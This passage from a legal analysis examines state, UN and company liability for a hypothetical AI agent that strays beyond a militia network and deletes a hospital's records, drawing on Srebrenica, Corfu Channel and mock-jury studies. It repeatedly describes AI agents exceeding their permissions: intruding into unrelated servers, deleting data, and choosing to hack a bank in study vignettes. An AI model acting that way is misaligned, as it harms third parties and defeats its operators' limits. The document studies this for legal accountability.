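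The argument for checking purchases is stronger than the argument for compliance by design. The rules Boutin cites require states to take precautions and review new weapons, but they do not clearly require a particular engineering approach. A state could comply by giving a crude agent very narrow permissions and having a person approve each step. The choice hardly matters for the hospital, since either method would probably have protected its server.

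A state that breaches these duties must stop the breach and, where appropriate, offer assurances that it will not repeat it. Another government could therefore object to an untested agent before it causes harm, if it knew about the agent. However, a state that takes the required care meets these duties even if harm occurs. Boutin notes that holding states strictly liable for military AI would require new rules.

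### Helping another state to commit a wrong

A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law. Under Article 16 of the 2001 text, the assisting state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must be one that would be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the act. The article mentions only knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether intention is necessary.

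Boutin gives the example of a military coalition in which one state's AI system suggests targets and another state is supposed to verify them. If the second state attacks without proper human approval, the supplying state may not know at first. Once it finds out, perhaps because the same targeting mistakes recur, it becomes responsible if it continues to supply targets. If responsibility also requires intention, the supplying state could reply that it wanted accurate attacks and regretted the mistakes.

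A state that knowingly exports surveillance or targeting software for unlawful use may also be responsible under Article 16. Boutin argues that the Arms Trade Treaty covers AI technologies that armies can use in weapons systems. The treaty forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows the recipient would use the items to commit war crimes. For other exports, the state must first assess the risk of serious violations.

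Complicity is usually harder to prove than a failure to prevent. Bosnia also accused Serbia of complicity in genocide and lost that claim, because it had not conclusively shown that anyone told Belgrade about the decision to kill the men. Awareness of a serious risk was enough to trigger the duty to prevent, but not to establish complicity.

The hospital's state could not rely on Article 16 if the deletion was the UN's act, because the UN is not a state. Article 58 of the 2011 text has a similar rule for states that help an organisation commit a wrong. State A supplied the crew and the agent, but nothing suggests that it knew the UN would use them against a hospital. A member state also does not become responsible under that article merely by acting in accordance with the organisation's rules, and lending troops to a UN mission normally accords with the UN's rules. The claim would be much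 stronger if the agent had already deleted data at two clinics and State A had then sent the mission more copies of it.

### What test failures do to a plea of unforeseeability

The developer in the hospital's case had seen similar intrusions in its own tests, so it can hardly claim that this one was unforeseeable. Its better defence is that it responded sensibly, for example by warning customers and improving its safeguards. It might also dispute how similar the tests were. If testers had switched off a model's safeguards and told it to attack, the resulting intrusion is weaker evidence of danger than one by a model told only to make a map.

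Those test results count against State A only if it had them or should have asked for them. After several companies disclosed in 2026 that models under test had broken into real systems, a government buying this kind of agent would have trouble explaining why it never asked. The International Court of Justice's climate opinion requires states to seek the information they need to judge a risk, and holds that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The court was again discussing environmental harm, but its reasoning fits AI tests well.

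If responsibility depends on what a defendant knew, a cautious lawyer might advise a company or an army not to test, because a failed test would create that knowledge. A rule that also covers what the defendant ought to have known removes most of the benefit of staying ignorant. Testing can also help the defendant, because finding and fixing a fault is good evidence of diligence.

State A could know that agents sometimes break into servers without knowing that this agent would damage this hospital. This makes a claim based on the right to life particularly hard to establish, because the European court's usual test requires a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of identified people. A general record of test failures would seldom prove such a risk. It would more easily support a claim that State A should have restricted the agent before using it, since that claim does not depend on predicting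 who would be harmed.

### State A's unused power to suspend the agent

What State A should have done depends on what its officials knew and how long they had. The original facts do not settle either point, so the following table considers several possibilities:

| What State A's officials knew or should have known | Time before the deletion | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests had produced similar intrusions | Months | Narrow the permissions or reject the agent |
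| The agent had strayed into a school's server | A week | Restrict it and warn the UN commander |
| The agent had just entered the hospital's server | 40 minutes | Suspend it |
| The agent had just entered the hospital's server | Two seconds | None by then; only earlier precautions could have helped |
| Nothing, despite proper tests and monitoring | None | None; State A was diligent |

In the 40-minute case, State A resembles Albania, which had time to warn the approaching ships. If officials had only two seconds, their failure to suspend the agent is almost irrelevant by itself. The hospital's state should then complain that State A let the agent run without an automatic limit or an earlier alert.

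State A might reply that suspending the agent would have disrupted a UN commander's operation. That concern is reasonable and could justify telephoning the commander first if there was time, but it would not justify doing nothing for 40 minutes. State A also kept the power to suspend the agent when it lent the unit, so using that power would not have broken its agreement with the UN.

Under a duty of due diligence, unlike under the power-to-prevent reading of effective control, State A would answer for the harm only if it had reason to use its off switch and unreasonably failed to. The same approach suits the developer, although its duty would come from national negligence law. The hospital has a fairly good argument if the developer saw the intrusion as it happened and could have cut off access, but would have to rely on the earlier tests if the developer learned of it too late.

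### What the claimant has to prove

The hospital's state would no longer need evidence that State A directed the deletion, but it would first have to identify a duty that binds State A. The Corfu Channel rule concerns a state's territory, and the crew may have run the agent from a UN base in another country. The climate opinion is somewhat broader. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* notes that it covers private actors within a state's "jurisdiction or effective control", but a court would have to extend it from the environment to computer networks.

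Knowledge would probably be the hardest element to prove, because State A holds the procurement files, the alerts and the minutes of meetings. The Corfu Channel judgment allows the hospital's state to rely on inferences, but they must be strong. The court also held that a state cannot simply plead ignorance when asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and may have to describe the inquiries it made. If State A refused to say who had been watching the agent that afternoon, a court could consider its silence along with the other evidence, though the silence alone would not prove the case.

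The hospital itself might be unable to rely on the international rule. The relatives of the Srebrenica victims could not rely on the duty to prevent genocide in a Dutch court and needed a duty of care in national law. The hospital would need one too, unless its government brought the claim.

Finally, the injured state must prove that the breach caused its loss. The International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have averted it by acting. Albania, by contrast, owed Britain compensation for the explosions. If State A had 40 minutes and a working off switch, its position would be much closer to Albania's.

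## Immunity, proof and the division of damages

A good claim does little for the hospital if no court will hear it. The UN is probably immune from suit everywhere, and State A is immune in most foreign courts for what its army does. The companies have no immunity, but they may be unable to pay €2 million. Others hold almost all the evidence.

### Why only the Netherlands was left to sue

The Mothers of Srebrenica sued the UN and the Netherlands in 2007. The UN never appeared in court, and the Dutch government asked the judges to uphold the UN's immunity. A 1946 convention protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity, which it had not done.

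According to *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and ors v Netherlands and United Nations* (2012), a report on the judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court held in 2012 that the UN kept its immunity even when the relatives had no other remedy against it, and that this immunity covered acts related to genocide.

The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands had denied them access to a court. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others against the Netherlands* (2013), the court declared the complaint inadmissible. It reasoned that if national courts could judge military operations authorised by the Security Council, individual states could interfere with the Council's work. The lack of another remedy did not change its conclusion. The court also noted that the claim against the Netherlands might still succeed.

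The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims. The UN's agreement with Bosnia provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. Papa, an international lawyer, argues that the Strasbourg court should have presumed that the UN's immunity was meant to be consistent with human rights, which could have led it to make immunity conditional on some other route to redress. Conditional immunity seems better, because the UN could still have kept national judges away from its operations by setting up the commission it had agreed to.

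Immunity stops a court from deciding whether the UN did anything wrong. In the Dutch litigation, everything Dutchbat did before 23:00 on 11 July 1995 was attributable to the UN and not to the Netherlands, so the relatives could not obtain damages for it from either.

The hospital would face the same problem if a court attributed the deletion to the UN alone. It could still submit a claim to the mission, since UN missions usually have a board that reviews claims by outsiders. But UN officials sit on these boards, and the UN does not accept liability for damage that arose from operational necessity. A UN lawyer would probably call the mapping of a militia's network an operational necessity.

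### Suing a foreign state over its agent

States have immunity too, but only in the courts of other countries. The relatives could sue the Netherlands because they sued in The Hague. The hospital could likewise sue State A in State A's courts, if State A's law allows claims over military operations abroad. Many countries restrict such claims.

It would be much harder for the hospital to sue State A in its local courts. Foreign courts can usually hear claims about a state's commercial dealings, such as an unpaid bill for servers, but not about its sovereign acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Germany had immunity even though the crimes were grave, some had taken place in Italy, and the victims had no other way to get compensation. The ruling covers what armed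 forces do during an armed conflict, so it would probably protect State A.

An intelligence agency that ran the same agent in peacetime would have a weaker claim to immunity. Many countries lift immunity for certain injuries that a foreign state causes on their territory. In spyware cases, courts have disagreed about where a remote intrusion takes place. In 2017 an American appeals court threw out a claim that Ethiopia had infected a computer in Maryland, because the whole wrong had to occur in the United States and Ethiopia had planned and directed the operation from abroad. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal allowed a claim by two dissidents against Bahrain, holding that a state which manipulates a computer in Britain from abroad is acting in Britain.

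These exceptions also often cover only physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the hospital's deleted records may count as neither. A patient whose treatment went wrong because the records were missing would fit the exceptions better, as they would under the EU's product liability rules.

The integrator and the developer generally cannot claim State A's immunity. When governments used spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group against WhatsApp's users, WhatsApp sued the company. NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign states, but an American appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. State immunity therefore tends to direct claims at the companies, even when a state chose the target.

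If State A's immunity blocks every lawsuit, the hospital's government can take up the claim. It can negotiate, or bring a case before an international court if State A has accepted that court's jurisdiction. The hospital would then depend on its government's willingness to enter a dispute with State A over €2 million.

### Who has to prove control

Because the Netherlands had transferred command of Dutchbat to the UN, the UN was presumed to control it, and the claimants in the 2019 case had to show an exception. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, they had to put forward enough facts to support the argument that the Netherlands had also controlled a specific act, and prove those facts if the Netherlands disputed them. Neither side challenged this burden of proof before the Supreme Court, so the court applied it without examining whether it was fair.

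Any gap in the evidence counted against the relatives. For example, they lost on the blocking positions, where Dutch soldiers were supposed to delay the Bosnian Serb advance, because the Court of Appeal could not establish that the Dutch government had given instructions about them that amounted to control.

The relatives had also offered to prove their case with situation reports from the time. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal of this offer because nobody had argued that the reports showed Dutch control over the disputed conduct. A hospital that asked for "all logs" in the hope of finding something useful could fail in the same way. It would do better to say that the message log for 14:00 to 15:00 will show State A's ministry telling the crew to widen the search.

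The Netherlands carried more of the burden of proof on wrongfulness than on control. For example, its argument that supplies in the compound were scarce failed because it had not substantiated the claim. This division is sensible because a government that explains its conduct by a food shortage should be able to say how much food there was.

The rule on control is harder to defend, because the government also knows what it told its troops. A court could soften the rule by letting the hospital rely on indirect evidence, as the International Court of Justice let Britain do against Albania. It could also require State A to disclose its messages to the crew before deciding whether the hospital has shown that an exception applies.

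### The records behind an AI agent

An agent leaves more written traces than a battalion in a collapsing enclave. The records that matter most in the hospital's case would probably be spread among at least five organisations:

| Record | What it could help to prove | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Task orders | Who chose the operation and set its limits | UN headquarters; State A's crew |
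| Permission settings and their change history | Who let the agent leave the militia's network, and when | The integrator; State A |
| Log of the agent's actions | What it entered and deleted, and in what order | State A's crew |
| Log of requests to the model | What the model received and produced | The developer or cloud host, unless the model ran on army machines |
| Alerts and stop requests | Who knew of the intrusion, and who refused to act | State A's ministry; the developer |
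| Test results | Whether anyone could have foreseen the intrusion | The developer |
| Server and backup records | When the intrusion happened and what was lost | The hospital |

The hospital holds only the last of these. The 1946 convention makes the UN's archives inviolable, so a court cannot force the UN to hand over the task order. State A may refuse to release military records on security grounds. The companies are the most promising source, and American law lets federal courts order companies in the United States to produce evidence for lawsuits abroad. But if the model ran on the army's own machines, its developer may have no log to produce.

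A crew member's request to suspend the agent could decide the case. Suppose a crew member messaged the capital at 14:05, "Agent is in a hospital server, request permission to suspend", and an official replied, "Continue". The official would have taken part in the specific act, as the Dutch Supreme Court required. If nobody replied, the message would not show control, but it would be excellent evidence for a claim that State A negligently failed to act.

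A screenshot of the permission settings taken a week after the deletion shows only who had access that day. To find out who had access during the mapping, the hospital needs the change history with times and account names, and it should ask for it quickly because companies routinely delete old logs. It should also ask who could use each account. If State A's crew and the integrator's engineers shared an administrator password, even an accurate log may not show who made the change.

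### How 30% became 10%

Even with complete records, the hospital must show what would have happened if State A had acted properly. In the Srebrenica case, the courts had to ask whether the men in the vehicle hall would have survived if Dutchbat had let them choose to stay. Neither side disputed before the Supreme Court that the Bosnian Serbs would have inspected the compound and found the men before Dutchbat left.

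The Court of Appeal nevertheless estimated a 30% chance of survival. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, the appeal court relied mainly on the Bosnian Serbs' apparent strategy of sparing UN troops and on the fact that they had so far left the troops in the compound alone. The first point was based largely on an assumption that Voorhoeve, the defence minister, had voiced on 12 July. Neither point showed what the Bosnian Serbs would have done once they discovered that Dutchbat was hiding men from them.

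The Supreme Court thought the men's prospects were very bleak. The Bosnian Serbs outnumbered and outgunned Dutchbat, could cut off its supplies, and had taken UN soldiers hostage in May to stop air strikes. But they might have hesitated to attack a UN base openly, and foreign governments might have put enough pressure on them in time. The court put the men's chances at 10%.

The Supreme Court could have sent this question back to a lower court, but it decided the matter itself because the events were 24 years old and the lawsuit was 12. Ryngaert and Spijkers report criticism of that decision, since the Supreme Court does not normally reassess facts, and of the figure it chose. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck had called even the 30% arbitrary, though he defended the method behind it.

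Lawyers call this method loss of a chance. The court multiplies the loss by the probability that proper conduct would have avoided it. If a relative's damage was €100,000, the Netherlands owed €10,000. The alternative is to award full damages if proper conduct would more likely than not have avoided the loss, and nothing otherwise. Under that rule the relatives would have received nothing at 10% or 30%.

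Legal systems differ on when to use the method. In 2005 the House of Lords refused to apply it in the case of a man whose doctor had delayed his cancer treatment, reducing his chance of recovery from 42% to 25%. The court required him to show that he would probably have recovered with prompt treatment.

Now suppose that State A's only wrong was its failure to suspend the agent, and that suspension would have had a 25% chance of saving the hospital's records. The calculation is:

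25% × €2 million = €500,000

State A would owe €500,000 under the Dutch approach and nothing under an all-or-nothing rule. If the chance had been 60%, it would owe €1.2 million under the Dutch approach and the full €2 million under an all-or-nothing rule. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore better for State A when the chance is below 50% and better for the hospital when it is above 50%.

The 25% would not limit the claim against the integrator. If narrower permissions would have stopped the agent from reaching the hospital, the integrator's carelessness caused the whole loss. The court has to work out the discount separately for each wrong by each party.

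For an AI agent, the estimate might be less of a guess than it was for the men in the compound. Experts could restore a copy of the server, rerun the agent many times and suspend it each time the alert appeared. If the records survived in 25 of 100 runs, a court would have some basis for an estimate of 25%. The rerun would be less useful if the developer had updated the model, or if nobody knew how quickly an official would have pressed the button.

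### Several wrongdoers and one loss

The Dutch courts did not reduce the 10% further to account for the role of the UN or the Bosnian Serbs. Under Dutch law, each person who must compensate the same damage is generally liable for all of it, and those who pay can seek to recover from the others. American lawyers call this joint and several liability.

Under proportionate liability, by contrast, each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a victim who is 1% at fault loses $100,000. Defendant A is rich and 1% at fault, and defendant B is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from A. Under proportionate liability, A owes only $1,000, and the victim bears the rest if B has no money.

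Each rule can be harsh, and many American states have compromised. Some make a defendant liable for all the damages only if it bears most of the fault. Others divide any share the victim cannot collect among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a 1983 California case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, two defendants were 10% and 40% at fault, and a third could not pay. The court raised the first two defendants' shares to 20% and 80%.

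The international rules are less developed. Under Article 47 of the 2001 text, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. It may not recover more than its loss, and a state that pays keeps any right of recourse it has against the others. Article 48 of the 2011 text applies much the same rule when an international organisation shares responsibility. The International Law Commission warned against assuming that national rules on joint liability apply in international law.

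These articles would apply if both State A and the UN answered for the agent's entry into the hospital's server (dual attribution). They do not obviously apply if the UN gave a reckless order and State A separately failed to stop the agent, because those are different wrongful acts that led to the same loss. The Corfu Channel case suggests that State A might still owe the full amount for whatever loss its own failure caused. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the damaged ships and the dead and injured sailors, and deducted nothing for the share of whoever had laid the mines. But in 2022, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court said that courts should make one party pay for everything in some situations and divide the responsibility in others, and it gave little guidance on how to choose.

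Boon criticises the Dutch Supreme Court for taking a narrow approach to shared responsibility, which she attributes to its preference for the 2001 text. A broader approach would have helped the relatives with conduct before 23:00, where their claims failed on attribution, but it would not have changed the 10%.

### Dividing the hospital's €2 million

Suppose a court finds that the UN, the integrator, State A and the developer all wronged the hospital, and that each wrong was a cause of the whole loss. For State A, the court must have relied on more than the late suspension, such as its decision to use an agent with permissions it knew were too wide. The court assigns 40% of the fault to the UN, 30% to the integrator, 20% to State A and 10% to the developer. The UN is immune, and the other three can pay.

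If each party is fully liable, the hospital can collect €2 million from any of the three. If it collects from the integrator, the integrator can then recover €400,000 from State A and €200,000 from the developer, leaving it to pay €1.4 million. If fault is divided, the hospital collects 60% of its loss, or €1.2 million, and bears the UN's €800,000 share itself.

| Rule | Integrator pays | State A pays | Developer pays | Hospital receives |
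|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault divided; UN share lost | €600,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 | €1.2 million |
| Fault divided; UN share reallocated | €1 million | €667,000 | €333,000 | €2 million |
| Each fully liable; integrator pays first | €1.4 million | €400,000 | €200,000 | €2 million |

The last row assumes that the integrator can recover only the others' own shares. If the others must also help cover the UN's share, the result is the same as in the row above. A liability cap in the integrator's contract with the developer could leave the integrator worse off.

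Reallocation seems the fairest of the three. The hospital did nothing wrong, so it should not bear the loss caused by the UN's immunity, and there is no good reason to put the whole €800,000 on whichever company the hospital happened to sue. But the details of the rule matter. Utah, for example, reallocates the fault of immune parties only if their combined share is below 40%, so the hospital would be fully compensated if that share were 39% but would lose €800,000 if it were 40%.

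If State A's only wrong was failing to suspend the agent, its liability could never exceed €500,000, even where every party is fully liable. This limit would affect the hospital only if the companies could not pay, because it would then collect €500,000 instead of €2 million.

### How people assign causation and blame

In an American civil trial, a jury may have to decide each party's percentage of fault. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how ordinary people judge cases of this kind, with nearly 700 participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings do not add up to 100 and are not shares of fault.

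The researchers varied how much the user had asked for and, in the fourth study, added the company that developed the system. The average causation ratings were:

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not in story |
| User asked for money; AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | Not in story |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | Not in story |
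| User told the AI to hack; developer had ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asked for money; developer had skipped proper tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. When the user ordered the hack, people treated the AI more like a tool, even though it carried out the theft. When the user asked only for money, they rated the AI as the greater cause. Giving the AI its own goal as well made no significant difference.

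Participants were stricter with humans than with AIs. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man to make money and he decided to rob the bank electronically. The man's average rating was 93 and the AI's was 27. An AI that made the same decision at a human's request had received 80.

Adding a careless developer to the story reduced the user's rating from 51 to 38, even though the new story also gave people a reason to be harder on the user, who had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating hardly moved. In the fifth study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating fell again, to 25. A defence lawyer for an operator would therefore have good reason to describe the product's components in detail.

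The hospital's case is closest to the last row of the table, in which the UN commander gave a harmless order and the agent chose a harmful way to carry it out. The developer's position is arguably worse than in that story, because it had run tests and seen similar intrusions. A jury might therefore assign it far more than 10% of the fault. But causation is only part of liability, and the ratings do not show whether participants thought the developer owed the bank a duty.

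Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens to the blame that jurors want to give an AI system, since it cannot pay damages. They had 199 Americans act as mock jurors, each judging two of four cases. In one case, a shop owner and a restaurant owner shared a server. The restaurant owner gave an AI system the password and told it to fix his slow website, and it deleted the shop's data to free up space. The shop lost $100,000.

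The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

When the AI was left out, the victim or the user took on some of its share in 71 of 97 cases (73%). If jurors had treated the AI as the company's responsibility, that share would have gone to the company. Much of the increase for victims and users was arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining shares to reach 100% raises all of them. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The lower figure is the better measure of how often jurors really changed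 their minds. One juror had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, that juror raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%.

A court could avoid this by assigning the AI's share of fault to its operator, as courts assign an employee's share to the employer. In a Pennsylvania case cited in the study, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer above the 60% at which Pennsylvania makes a defendant liable for all the damages.

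Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under such a rule, jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers showed some jurors how their fault percentages would translate into money under various all-or-nothing rules. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who saw ordinary proportional rules. One juror made what they called "a small adjustment", lowering the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his claim.

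The proposal would protect victims when blame moves from the AI to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 cases. In the shared-server case, jurors put an average of 41% of the fault on the shop owner, who had managed the server badly and ignored two emails recommending backups. The hospital did not let anyone's agent into its server, so it should fare much better. But if it had kept no backups and a jury held it 10% at fault for that, its €2 million claim would fall to €1.8 million before anyone divided the rest.
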